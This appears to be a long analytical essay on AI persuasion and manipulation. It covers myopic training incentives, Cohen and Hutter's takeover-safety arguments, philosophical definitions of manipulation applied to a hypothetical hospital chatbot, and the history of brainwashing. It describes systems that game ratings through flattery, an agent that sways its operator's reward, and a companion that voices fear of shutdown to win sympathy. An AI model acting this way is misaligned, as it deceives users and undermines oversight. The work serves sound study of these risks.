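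Short horizons can create problems too, and no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users. Clickbait raises engagement today but reduces trust later, so a myopic recommender keeps promoting it, while one that counts later engagement may learn to stop. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

It can also be hard to tell whether training is myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between an incentive that is present and one that a learner can detect. Making users more predictable might improve a recommender's future accuracy, but a myopic recommender isn't rewarded for that, so it can't detect the incentive. But suppose an outer process trains several recommenders at once and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Its comparisons reflect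 later results, so it can favour a recommender that happened to make its users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues found that this sometimes happened in small test environments. A company that tries out five myopically trained chatbots for a month and keeps the one people return to most is running a similar outer process.

The timing of ratings matters too. If raters read a whole conversation before they grade each reply, early replies can earn credit for making the raters more receptive to later ones. Grading each reply before the conversation continues avoids this, but a single reply can still be long and persuasive, and *MONA* acknowledges that very long or high-impact single steps are very hard to evaluate.

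### Three systems that could send the same reply

The appeal to the father could come from at least three kinds of system, and people often confuse them.

- The system plans to control people. It might want the user to move because they would know nobody in the new city and would depend on it more. It would accept a low rating today if that helped the plan.
- The system has merely learned which phrasings score well. It has no plan for the user, and it would never give up a thumbs-up now for something later. This is the chatbot in the job example.
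- The system has no aim of its own, but someone who does have one is using it. A recruiter has told it to get candidates to accept, and it does as instructed. Its training may have rewarded nothing except following instructions well.

A chatbot's flattery is good evidence that it has learned to phrase things that way, but not that it has a plan. A developer who shows that a chatbot has no plans has not shown what a recruiter could do with it. The remedies also differ, because a better training score would change the chatbot's habit of flattery but might not make the recruiter's instructions any less effective.

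*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a self-described speculative essay, is mostly about systems that serve someone else's aim. One example is a "coach" that reads the conversation so far and tells a human what to say next. The human has the aim and talks to the target, while the coach only has to predict how the target will react.

Kokotajlo gave several reasons why such tools might become powerful before AI systems match people at most tasks. Language models can easily measure things like a person's ideology, which developers can use as a training target. The tools can also learn from millions of conversations, while earlier propagandists had only slow and noisy results to learn from. He thought modest gains would matter, such as a coach making requests 30 percent more likely to succeed. Still, he expected progress to be slow, defences to improve and societies to become modestly worse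 at reasoning together. He gave a 5 percent chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) goes further into who would deploy persuasive systems and why. Persuasion is easy to train for because an attempt takes minutes and trainers can then ask people what they think. At 20 dollars an hour, 100 million dollars would buy about 30 million ten-minute chats. The selector that Hackenburg and colleagues later built for political persuasion needed about 56,000 earlier conversations, less than a five-hundredth as many. Advertisers spent roughly 400 billion dollars on digital advertising in 2020, so there was also plenty of money for persuasion.

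Barnes also sketched a pessimistic scenario in which AI companions are free to use and marketers pay to have them promote products. Later, the companies that run them fight regulation by making users feel sorry for a companion that "is afraid of getting modified or shut down". The companion needs no view of its own about regulation, because the company already opposes it. In another scenario, nobody intends to persuade anyone, but assistants that learn from customer feedback get the best ratings when they give compelling arguments for the user's side and feeble ones for the other, so they learn to do that. This is another case of learned phrasing, and it may surprise the firm as much as the user.

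Barnes gave a 15 percent chance that highly persuasive AI would arrive at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, and a 30 percent chance each that moderately persuasive companions and assistants would. Barnes called these numbers "very made-up" and rated the whole threat at perhaps a tenth of that from the more standard ways AI might escape human control. One doubt is that what people say they believe straight after a chat may differ from what they really believe, so a system trained on their answers could become good at producing polite agreement and little else.

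The recruiter's chatbot is a difficult case for the second view. Even if a developer removed user ratings from training, the recruiter would still get the appeal to the father by asking for it. Better training in following instructions might even make the appeal more effective. Supporters of the view can reply that developers could also reward the system for refusing such requests. The danger would then depend on what training rewards, but only if the developer controls the final version. A recruiter who can retrain the model can choose a different reward.

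### The argument that short-term objectives are safe

A system that only has to do well at a short-term task seems to have little reason to take over the world. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter make this case for imitation learners, which learn to predict what a human would do or write next. Training pushes these systems to imitate humans well. Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an AI system that did so would be a terrible imitation of a human.

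Cohen and Hutter also answer the worry that some part of the system might seize the world's resources to make its predictions more accurate. Gaining control is most plausibly useful for goals that take a long time, and a prediction is finished almost at once. The part that produces it doesn't have to model anything that happens after the computation ends. They contrast this with agents trained to plan over the long term, which they consider dangerous.

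Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, had applied similar reasoning to an agent that learns from rewards. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It maximises reward only for the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door to leave. It can't affect the outside world until then, and by then it has received all its rewards, so power outside would be useless to it. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the argument, adds that the agent must also believe that later events outside can't change its rewards. An agent that thought its reward was the number stored on the computer might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later change that number.

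These arguments are fairly convincing about takeover, which is all they were meant to cover, but they do not rule out manipulation within a conversation. In the sealed room, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator reads it and can type in a reward between 0 and 1. Because the operator is also in the room, a message can change the operator's state of mind, and therefore the reward, within the same episode, and the door does not prevent this. Episodes can also contain many exchanges, so the agent could spend the early ones putting the operator in a generous mood.

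Imitation learning seems to do better at first. During training, the system's score depends on how well it predicts text that already exists. Nobody reads its output and reacts, so the score does not depend on s' and there is no influence incentive. But the argument from human history, that nobody has ever taken over humanity, does not help here, because many people have made a friend feel guilty to get their way, some of them in writing. A faithful imitator of those people would do the same in similar conversations.

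There is probably a limit to how well a system that only imitates people would manipulate them. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there is no reason to expect pure imitation to take a system beyond the abilities of the people it imitates. This is some comfort, although a system with the skills of one good salesman could still talk to millions of people at once.

After imitation, however, developers train most chatbots on ratings, and the second bracket returns. It can return even when the final step looks like imitation. Meta's researchers, for example, trained a chatbot to imitate the best of four replies, but they chose that reply by predicting which one users would give a heart. Whether a system is safe in this respect depends on whether someone's reaction decided which examples it learned from, and training called "imitation learning" can still use examples chosen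 that way.

### Whether satisfying users holds them back

The worry so far has been that ratings reward some bad ways of pleasing people. The 2026 essay *The Frictionless Double* goes much further, claiming that optimising a model for its users until it scores highest on all the usual measures "will inevitably" produce something that feels ideal to them but works against their long-term development. The essay says at the start that its author is not a researcher.

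The essay argues for parts of this view. Products that frustrate people lose users, so companies will tend to ship the agreeable version even if nobody intends any harm. The essay also argues that tests of single replies will miss damage that builds up over months. It then considers what changes when a company, rather than the user, decides what to optimise. The system previously removed a person's reluctance as a by-product of pleasing them, but now removing it becomes the purpose because it could prevent a sale.

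The claim that pleasing people leads to harming them has much less support. The author asserts that people acquire some abilities through shame, grief or the collapse of a belief that once felt true, and that a system trained to avoid causing pain will also avoid many of the conditions in which people change deeply. The first claim rests on personal observation, and the author limits it to some people in some circumstances. Even if it is true, people who use a chatbot that causes no distress will still face distress elsewhere in their lives, such as at work or with their children. Users may also give high ratings to honest criticism, at least when they have asked for it. The essay does not rule this out, so it has not shown that the harm follows "inevitably". In the comments, the author withdrew a different claim, that people with a certain kind of introspective skill would solve the problem,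 but kept the main one.

A weaker version of the claim has a better argument for it. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content. A longer horizon helped with clickbait because disappointed users eventually lowered the score, but it won't help Alice because her ratings never fall. The Alice who made the request might be horrified by the result, but only the later, contented Alice rates it.

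## The view that the wrong lies in how the influence works

Alice asked for help with her diet, and her assistant soothed her instead. Many people would object to this without knowing how the assistant was trained. The soothing gave Alice no reason to eat one thing rather than another, yet it changed what she ate. On the third view, that is enough to wrong her, because influence that bypasses a person's own judgement is objectionable even when the effect is small, nobody intended it and the person ends up no worse off.

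Anyone who holds this view needs a way to tell wrongful influence from good advice. Philosophers have proposed several tests, which mostly give the same result for lies. The results differ for true, relevant and polite messages that the sender chose because a simulation of the reader predicted they would work.

### The knee operation

In an invented case, Anna can't decide whether to have a knee operation. She has read the hospital's leaflet, which sets out the risks and benefits fairly. The hospital's chatbot has a detailed model of her and simulates her reaction to fifty true sentences about the operation. It sends her the one most likely to make her book, which says that most patients are walking their dogs again within twelve weeks. Anna, who has a dog, books the operation.

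She already had the other facts, so the chatbot hid nothing about the operation from her. A friend could have told her the same thing and nobody would have minded. If something is wrong, it has to do with why the chatbot chose that sentence. It has no plans for Anna beyond this reply, and it would have told her about climbing stairs if the simulation had favoured that.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

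*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides most accounts of manipulation into three groups. One treats manipulation as bypassing people's reason, another as tricking them, and the third as pressuring them.

Subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, is the clearest example of bypassing reason. A message flashes past and people buy a drink without thinking about it. Anna read the sentence and thought about it, so the chatbot did not bypass her reason in this sense. But guilt-tripping doesn't bypass reason in this sense either, since the victim is usually thinking hard. Noggle concludes that this definition of manipulation is too narrow.

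A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. It might include the leaflet's use of the dog, because the leaflet could have made the same point by saying that most patients regain full mobility, and the dog adds a pleasant picture. However, this version would also include dressing up for a job interview and choosing vivid examples when teaching.

Defenders of "nudges", small changes in presentation that push people towards one option, point out that some influence is unavoidable. A surgeon has to mention either the 90 percent survival rate or the 10 percent death rate first, and the chatbot has to open with something. Noggle replies that Jones can't avoid bumping into people on a packed subway train, but this doesn't entitle him to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes, making the rival miss an interview. The case shows that the unavoidability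 of some influence doesn't excuse deliberate influence. It leaves open whether deliberate influence is always wrong, because the missed interview is part of what is wrong with Jones's bump.

Some philosophers define manipulation by the damage it does to a person's reasoning, rather than by whether it bypasses that reasoning. Massimo Renzo, for example, thinks manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons, leading them to do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. If long walks are a large part of why Anna wants a working knee, she booked for a good reason, and on Renzo's account she has no grounds for complaint. According to Noggle, supporters of such accounts need to specify which kind of reasons they mean, because there are many, including moral, prudential, subjective and objective reasons.

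Trickery can use true statements as well as lies. Noggle (1996) argued that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. On his account, a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of one of these ideals. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about recent crashes.

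Whether the chatbot tricked Anna therefore depends on whether the dog took up more of her attention than it deserved. If her husband does all the walking, it probably did. Supporters of the trickery account disagree about whose standard applies. Some think a manipulator must try to produce a state of mind that the manipulator regards as faulty. The chatbot has no opinion about what Anna ought to think about, so by this standard it can't trick her, however distorted her thinking becomes. Others think the state of mind only has to be faulty in fact, so a system without opinions can trick people.

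On the accounts that focus on pressure, there is nothing wrong with the chatbot's sentence. Their standard example is a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, so the patient takes it to avoid upsetting him. Anna, by contrast, loses nothing by ignoring the chatbot. If it mentioned the dog every morning for a month, it would be nagging her, and that would be wrong on these accounts.

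### Influence that stays hidden

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. They defend the definition with two stories about a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, friends parade fine martinis in front of the person, who gives in. The friends have tempted the person but not manipulated them, because the person could see what the friends were doing and resist it. In the second, friends quietly share articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing the person will see them, and the person decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, even though the person agrees staying sober was the better choice.

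The case of the shared articles closely resembles Anna's. In both, the information is relevant and useful, but the target doesn't know it was selected to produce a decision. By this definition, the chatbot manipulated Anna if she had no idea how it chose its words.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that "hidden" is too hard to define, since nobody understands every psychological mechanism that affects them. Susser and colleagues answer that people manage with reliable assumptions, and that an influence is hidden when it violates those assumptions. Smokers understand roughly why cigarette packets carry frightening pictures. If they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to put the pictures there to get smokers to drink, they would rightly feel manipulated.

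Anna probably assumes that a hospital's chatbot mentions what a nurse would think important. That assumption is false, because the chatbot chooses its words by simulating their effect on her. Once everybody knows that chatbots do this, people will no longer make that assumption, and the same sentence, chosen in the same way, might no longer count as manipulation. This is an odd result for anyone who thinks the method of selection is what wrongs her.

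Overt tactics are another difficulty for this definition. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, yet most people would call the nagging manipulative. Susser and colleagues accept that open guilt trips and temptations fall outside their definition. In their view, a person who can't resist such a tactic has been coerced, and one who could have resisted has simply acted on bad reasons. This keeps the definition intact but departs a long way from how people use the word "manipulative".

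Their definition also bears on the first two views. They say that targeting a particular person makes manipulation more effective and more worrying but isn't necessary for it. A hospital could manipulate Anna without any model of her by secretly testing sentences on patients in general and sending everyone the one that worked best. The influence doesn't have to change what she does, either. Even if she would have booked anyway, someone interfered with how she made up her mind, and people care about that as well as the result. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whom they quote, wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would choose better.

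However, Susser and colleagues require that somebody intends the influence to be hidden. A chatbot that has merely learned which phrasings get bookings doesn't intend anything, and its developers may not know what it has learned. Manipulation is also hard to prove, because the proof must show how the influence affected the person's decision. Susser and colleagues therefore concentrate on "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A hospital that installs the simulator without telling anyone would probably be engaging in such a practice.

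Cheong drops the requirement of intent. She defines AI manipulation as subtle, covert influence on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the user's full awareness. The knee chatbot easily meets this definition, but almost any chatbot might too, since no user is *fully* aware of how its wording affects them.

### Indifference to reasons

A different account fits the chatbot better. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk writes that manipulation is sometimes overt, and that all of it is "careless influence". The manipulator doesn't care whether the method reveals any reasons for the target to do what the manipulator wants. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference", because readers pictured lazy people, while many manipulators plan with great care. He compares manipulation to sharing fake news, which people often do to show which group they belong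 to, rather than because the story gives anyone a reason to believe something.

The friend over coffee mentions the dog because she thinks the walks matter to Anna, while the chatbot mentions it because the predicted chance of a booking was highest with that sentence. The sentence does give Anna a reason, but that isn't why the chatbot sent it. On Klenk's account, the chatbot manipulates her and the friend doesn't, though they use the same words.

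An engineer could test this difference by adding a fifty-first sentence that tells Anna the surgeon shares her birthday. This is true but has no bearing on her knee. If the simulation gives the sentence the highest score, the chatbot will send it, but the friend would not.

Calling a chatbot indifferent can mean that the quality of the reasons in a message doesn't affect whether the chatbot selects it. A thermostat doesn't care about reasons either, but this sense of the word doesn't apply to it because it doesn't select messages. Indifference of this kind depends on how the system scores messages, so we can apply the term without knowing whether the system has a mind.

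Klenk's account risks counting too much as manipulation. A health agency might test two honest vaccination reminders and send everyone the one that brought more people to the clinic. If the agency chose by attendance alone, it was indifferent to reasons, yet few people would object. The agency could answer that it first threw out every reminder that gave a poor reason, so reasons did affect the result. The hospital could do the same and delete the birthday. Klenk's account then needs to specify how much concern for reasons is enough.

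Anna may have little to complain about if the dog really was her best reason. The defect is in the chatbot, and it will show up with another patient, when the highest-scoring sentence is about a birthday instead of that patient's best reason.

### Choices that would not survive better thinking

Christian Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024) defines manipulation by its effect on the reader rather than the sender's intent. A statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly, with the relevant information and enough time to think. Suppose Anna took another month and talked to two surgeons and a physiotherapist. If she would then choose physiotherapy, the sentence manipulated her, even though it was true and nobody meant to mislead her. It didn't manipulate her if she would still book, whatever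 the simulation was for.

The definition requires no intent, which suits systems whose intentions are unclear or absent. Tarsney also argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another. But to apply the definition, someone has to work out what Anna would choose under better conditions. Her actual choice won't reveal this, and a good estimate might require a model of her as detailed as the one that raised the concern.

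Tarsney's definition also permits secretly steering people towards the right choice, as the friends who shared the calorie articles did. Noggle discusses a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, until someone manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He suggests that most people would probably think the manipulation was justified, but that it would have been better to help her in some other way. If so, Tarsney's definition leaves out something that is wrong with manipulation. But Tarsney wanted a standard for AI-generated content, and a standard can be useful without covering every wrong.

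### Four criteria for AI systems

In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues discuss how to measure manipulation that an AI system's designers did not intend. Their four criteria are incentive, intent, covertness and harm. All but intent apply about as easily to a system with no goal as to one that has goals.

The knee chatbot has an influence incentive if its training rewarded bookings. But an incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive. A network with random settings has a minute chance of producing a perfect piece of manipulation. More realistically, a language model can pick up manipulative phrases from novels, so anyone checking for incentives has to examine the training data as well as the objective.

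They say a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They report a definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, under which a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to serve its objective better. The knee chatbot meets all three conditions, because it sent the sentence, could have sent any of forty-nine others, and predicted that none would do better. So a system with no goal beyond the current reply can still intend a booking, in this thin sense.

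The answer is less clear if training has already built the preference into the chatbot, so that it writes about dogs without simulating anybody. Any predictions it makes are then implicit and hard to read. Kenton and colleagues suggest a related test, which is to check whether a system would adapt if its actions affected the world differently. If Anna's dog died and the chatbot's model of her registered this, the simulating chatbot would change the subject at once, while the trained one might carry on about dogs until someone retrained it. Anna could get the same sentence from either, so a definition that requires intent might protect her from only one of them.

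Carroll and colleagues still see a reason to keep intent in the definition of manipulation, which they think would be somewhat too loose if it counted accidents. Systems try out unusual behaviour while they learn, and one might do something covert and harmful once, by accident.

Covertness is the degree to which people don't know how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that people who know about an influence and agree to it are being persuaded, and people who know about it but don't agree are being coerced. The nagging teenager fits neither description well. Even when a system has no plan, its users can be unaware of how it picks its words. Covertness is hard to measure because asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes, and even the developers may not know the true answer.

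Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. For Anna, the alternative is easy to describe, because she would have had the leaflet and no message. For someone who has used a social media feed for years, it could be a random feed, a chronological one or no feed at all, and the result depends on which one is used. People also disagree about which changes are harmful, particularly in politics. But leaving harm out of the definition is worse, because then any deliberate influence counts as manipulation, even when a tutoring program arranges maths exercises so that students learn more.

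Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition of manipulation. They conclude that without an agreed definition or reliable measurements, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people, and that precautions are probably justified.

### Whether brainwashing is wrong because it works

In the thread under *Hacking humans*, Armstrong suggested that people judge persuasion partly by how well it works, and a commenter doubted that this was a full explanation. A reply defended the idea with the example of conservative parents who panic when their children go to university. On this account, the parents are frightened because they expect their children to come home with different values, not really because of what the courses cover or how lecturers teach.

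Effectiveness alone can't make brainwashing wrong. The proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers convinces nearly everyone who follows it, and nobody calls that brainwashing. An interrogator who keeps a prisoner awake for twenty days wrongs him even if the prisoner doesn't change his mind.

The test proposed in the thread works better. If an AI can convince any human of any belief under some condition C, such as twenty minutes of polite text chat, then C doesn't constrain the AI's power enough, and the process is unlikely to track the truth. The proof about primes passes this test because nobody can produce an equally good proof that there are finitely many primes. Universities also pass, because lecturers may change a student's politics but would struggle to convince her that Paris is in Spain.

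A hypothetical example shows what people lose when a conversation fails the test. Suppose the knee operation is right for half of all patients like Anna. When patients think for themselves, 80 percent of those for whom it is right book it, as do 30 percent of the others. The operation is then right for 73 percent of the patients who book. Now suppose a chatbot can get 90 percent of both groups to book. The operation is right for only 50 percent of the patients who book, so a patient's decision to book no longer makes it more likely that the operation is right for her.

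The claim about truth needs a qualification. If an AI could convince anyone of anything, but the operations it recommended were right nine times out of ten, its patients would be right just as often. Their decisions would track the truth only because the AI's recommendations did, and their own thinking would contribute nothing. That seems close to what people dislike about brainwashing, even when the beliefs are true.

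Another comment in the thread pointed out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. An AI that could convince six people in ten, and only about money, would pass the test and could still do a lot of damage. No known persuader can convince every person of every claim, so they would all pass the test if it were taken literally. A version that allows for degrees would be more useful. Researchers could have the same AI argue for true claims and for false ones under C, and compare how much people's beliefs change. The smaller the difference, the less C protects them. However, this version evaluates a kind of conversation, so it can't be used to determine whether one sentence about a dog manipulated Anna.

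### What autonomy requires

Many philosophers explain the wrong of manipulation by its effect on autonomy, but Sarah Buss disagrees. She argues that a manipulator usually leaves the choice to the target, and that an autonomous person wouldn't always object to manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. Whether she is right depends on what autonomy requires. Some theories define autonomy by what people endorse now, and others by how they came to want it.

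Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Two addicts may crave the same drug, while only one wishes the craving didn't move him to act. Only that addict acts against his own will when he takes the drug. Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) similarly describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and accept them or try to change them. If Anna thinks about her wish to walk the dog and is glad that it moves her, both theories give a reason to call her choice autonomous.

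Carroll and colleagues mention a practical version of this idea, which is to ask users after a change whether they approve of it. But the influence that caused the change may also have produced the approval. Bob, who valued conspiracy theories only after the system had converted him, would presumably approve of his conversion.

Suppose one assistant nags people like Alice into eating better, and a year later 70 percent of them are glad. Another soothes them until they no longer mind eating badly, and a year later 95 percent are glad. If developers trained an assistant on later approval, it would learn to soothe people. But perhaps 80 percent would have approved in advance of being changed to eat better, and 10 percent of being changed to not mind eating badly.

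More reflection doesn't solve this, because influence can shape the desires people use to judge their other desires. Philosophers who write about free will imagine victims who could endorse their entire outlook even though someone else had reprogrammed it. Dworkin therefore required "procedural independence", meaning that a person's reflection must be free of influences that subvert it. But then we need to know which influences subvert reflection, and the account becomes circular if it also defines manipulation as whatever undermines autonomy.

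Asking the person in advance prevents the system from choosing the judge, but it also gives a lot of weight to what the person already wants. Many people, for example, would have refused at fifteen to become the adults they are now happy to be.

John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) looks at how a desire developed. Roughly, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they didn't resist the process that led to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention, and if they can judge this with a reasonably clear head. If Anna learns about the fifty sentences and the simulation and doesn't mind, her choice was probably her own. If she feels that the hospital manipulated her, it may not have been, even if she still wants the operation. Alice could likewise enjoy her relaxed attitude to food but be appalled to learn where it came from.

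Influence can corrupt this judgement as well. A user who has come to trust a chatbot completely may approve of any account of how it changed them. Christman excludes reflection that the process itself has impaired, which brings back some of Dworkin's problem. Still, people can judge a process before it begins, without knowing what it will lead them to want or do. The hospital could ask new patients whether they would mind a chatbot that tests sentences on a model of them and sends the one most likely to get a yes. The chatbot would not yet have influenced their answers, and those answers would not tie them to what they want today.

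Comparing a person's earlier and later opinions works less well for someone who has talked to chatbots for years. Cheong observes that people use chatbots as sounding boards while their ideas are still forming, so there may be no earlier opinion to compare.

### A right to mental self-determination

In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argue that the law protects people's bodies systematically but their minds only piecemeal. They propose a human right to mental self-determination and a new criminal offence for severe interventions in other people's minds.

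They distinguish two ways to influence a mind. Direct interventions, such as drugs or electrical stimulation, act on the brain without passing through perception and thought. Indirect ones, such as speech, reach a person through the senses and are processed by the mind in the ordinary way. Direct intervention without consent is much harder to justify. Indirect intervention is usually permissible because people have to be able to talk to each other, though some manipulation goes too far. The sentence about the dog is indirect and mild, so it would hardly violate the right.

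Armstrong worried that an AI might achieve the results of brainwashing through quiet conversation alone, which exposes a weakness in this view. A year of well-chosen sentences could perhaps change Anna as much as a drug would, and anyone applying a law that sorted interventions mainly by their route would be slow to notice. But if the law sorted interventions only by how much they change people, it would be hard to justify allowing universities, which also change people a great deal.

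Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation, and that when it is wrong, it violates some other right. In cases like Anna's, that could be a right to mental self-determination. But Noggle warns that the rights in Gibert's argument need independent support, or they will seem invented to fit the cases. Cheong draws on an existing right, freedom of thought, which she thinks courts have treated as little more than a declaration.

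Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the forms governments should regulate. Under such a law, the hospital might never need to decide whether its chatbot manipulated Anna. It could start by deciding whether to tell patients how the chatbot chooses its sentences.

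## The view that people are hard to steer

The knee chatbot that got Anna to book is hypothetical. Sceptics, who hold the fourth view, doubt that a real one would have much success. Some of their best evidence comes from the 1950s, when Americans feared that an enemy had learned to control minds.

### The scare over "brainwashing"

The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" in 1950. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) traces the word to the Chinese phrase *hsi nao*, "cleansing the mind", which meant that people should wash away the old society's ideas before taking their place in the new Communist one. Wolff and Hinkle complained in *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination* that attempts to define the term scientifically had only strengthened the public's impression that brainwashing was an esoteric technique.

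The Korean War made the word "brainwashing" famous. Some American prisoners confessed to germ warfare, others made propaganda broadcasts, and a few refused to go home when the war ended in 1953. The website Korean War Educator lists 7,140 Americans captured, 4,418 returned and 21 who refused, or about one in 200 of those who had the choice. The historian Brian McKnight, who wrote *We Fight for Peace* about the men who refused, counts 23. Two of the 23, Edward Dickenson and Claude Batchelor, later left the group, according to Foreword Reviews' notice of the book. This probably explains the difference. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's review of *We Fight for Peace* (2016), the captors had looked for prisoners who seemed likely to refuse and tried to persuade them, and nearly all of those who stayed eventually went back to the United States.

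Edgar Schein, one of the Army psychologists who met the returning prisoners, concluded that the indoctrination was "not very effective" but that the captors' social control was. The captors broke up the bonds among the prisoners, so that men cooperated without changing their minds. According to the blog Global Dashboard, this cooperation could begin with a prisoner admitting that America had faults. He would then write and sign a list of them, and later share it in a discussion group or on the radio. Schein found that most of the men collaborated at some point, by doing things that seemed trivial to them.

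Schein and two colleagues then looked for stronger cases. They interviewed fifteen people from a group of civilians whom the Chinese government had imprisoned, typically for three to five years. On their release, some of this group had told reporters they were spies and deserved their punishment, though there was no evidence that they had spied. In prison, cellmates had criticised them around the clock, and guards had put some in chains.

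Even this treatment rarely changed people permanently. Some repatriates repeated Communist slogans when they arrived in Hong Kong but recovered their old views within a year. A very small group kept some new attitudes, such as a greater concern for the poor and a harsher opinion of American society, but Schein and colleagues found no one even in this group who had switched their basic loyalty to the Communists. A new attitude was more likely to last if the person found people at home who supported it.

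This is strong evidence against total control by talk alone. The captors decided what their prisoners ate and whom they saw, which a chatbot doesn't do. But Schein and colleagues chose their fifteen subjects because they had experienced the method at its most intense, so we can't use the sample to estimate what share of prisoners changed. Many prisoners also had good reason to hate their captors. Someone who had seen a single act of Communist brutality was almost immune, because he would never again find the Communists credible. People who use a chatbot usually start out on good terms with it. Language also matters. One prisoner said the pressure got much worse once he had learned Chinese.

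### Conversion and its critics

From the 1970s, people applied the word "brainwashing" to new religious movements such as the Unification Church, whose members were known as Moonies. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the church's recruitment for *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). She found that about nine in ten people who attended its workshops did not join, and most who did left of their own accord within two years.

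Theories of brainwashing are now outside the academic mainstream, according to Bitter Winter's *The Truth Please About Steven Hassan*, though the magazine sides with the religious movements. *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'* gives a similar account of scholarly opinion but says the research is hard to check, because much of it appeared in books or in papers that aren't online. *"Cults," Coercion, and Control*, however, describes commentators who are reviving the idea by borrowing the term "coercive control" from research on domestic abuse.

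The historian Rebecca Lemov thinks sceptics dismiss brainwashing too easily. Lemov (2025) says that it "hides itself in plain sight", because people who have changed under pressure look as if they chose to. Her example is Patty Hearst. A guerrilla group kidnapped Hearst in 1974, and cameras later recorded her robbing a bank with them. Hearst said, "I accommodated my thoughts to coincide with theirs." At her trial, four experts compared her treatment to that of the prisoners in Korea.

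*The Brainwashing Myth*, an article on the university website Alternative Considerations of Jonestown & Peoples Temple, argues that brainwashing is an untestable hypothesis because nobody could prove that it doesn't exist. That criticism is fair if every apparently free choice counts as a sign of hidden control, but narrower claims can be tested. Researchers can measure how many people convert, how far their views move, and how many still hold the new views five years later, which is roughly what Schein and Barker did.

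Their results don't rule out serious harm. The statistics count someone who gave ten years to a group before leaving only as a person who left. A method that works on 1 person in 100 is nearly useless to a missionary, but a chatbot with 100 million users and the same success rate could affect a million people.

### The same quarrel about chatbots

In 2025 people in an online discussion argued over whether OpenAI's GPT-4o was "brainwashing" its users, who had campaigned to get it back after the company withdrew it. One commenter rejected the word because he argued that it makes a chatbot sound like radiation, an outside force that damages anyone exposed to it for long enough. He thought people are drawn to cults and chatbots because part of their own mind finds something there that they can't get elsewhere. He compared them to someone who has been single for years, becomes infatuated, and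 drops everything to move to another city, although the person they fell for did nothing to bring this about. On this account, it makes more sense to ask which needs a chatbot is meeting than how many hours with it are safe.

Another commenter replied that social conditioning clearly works, since in some societies 98 percent of people share a religion. He saw brainwashing as an intense form of social conditioning. Prisoners who lost their new beliefs in America may simply have been conditioned the other way once they returned. Cults struggle because they teach minority beliefs to people who mostly want to fit in. Widespread beliefs can seem just as strange to outsiders, but Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* points out that psychiatrists don't count them as delusions.

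The reply shows that people's beliefs are open to influence, but not that a chatbot can influence them. Conditioning happens over a whole childhood and through nearly everyone a person knows. A chatbot is only one source, and the user's family may all disagree with it. The comparison would be closer if the family took advice from the same model.

The infatuation story also leaves out the effect of training. If a developer trains a chatbot on whatever keeps users coming back, it may learn to meet their needs in a way that makes them reluctant to meet those needs elsewhere. The person in the other city wasn't trained on the reactions of millions of lonely people. The chatbot user's need is still their own, but "they did it to themselves" is then only part of the explanation.

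### Defences against strangers

*Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), by Dan Sperber and six co-authors, gave sceptics a theory of why people resist influence. Speakers often gain by misleading listeners. If listeners believed everything, they would lose so much that they would do better to stop listening, and communication would break down. Since it hasn't, people must have evolved ways to check what others tell them. They judge whether the speaker is competent and means well, and they check the content against what they already believe.

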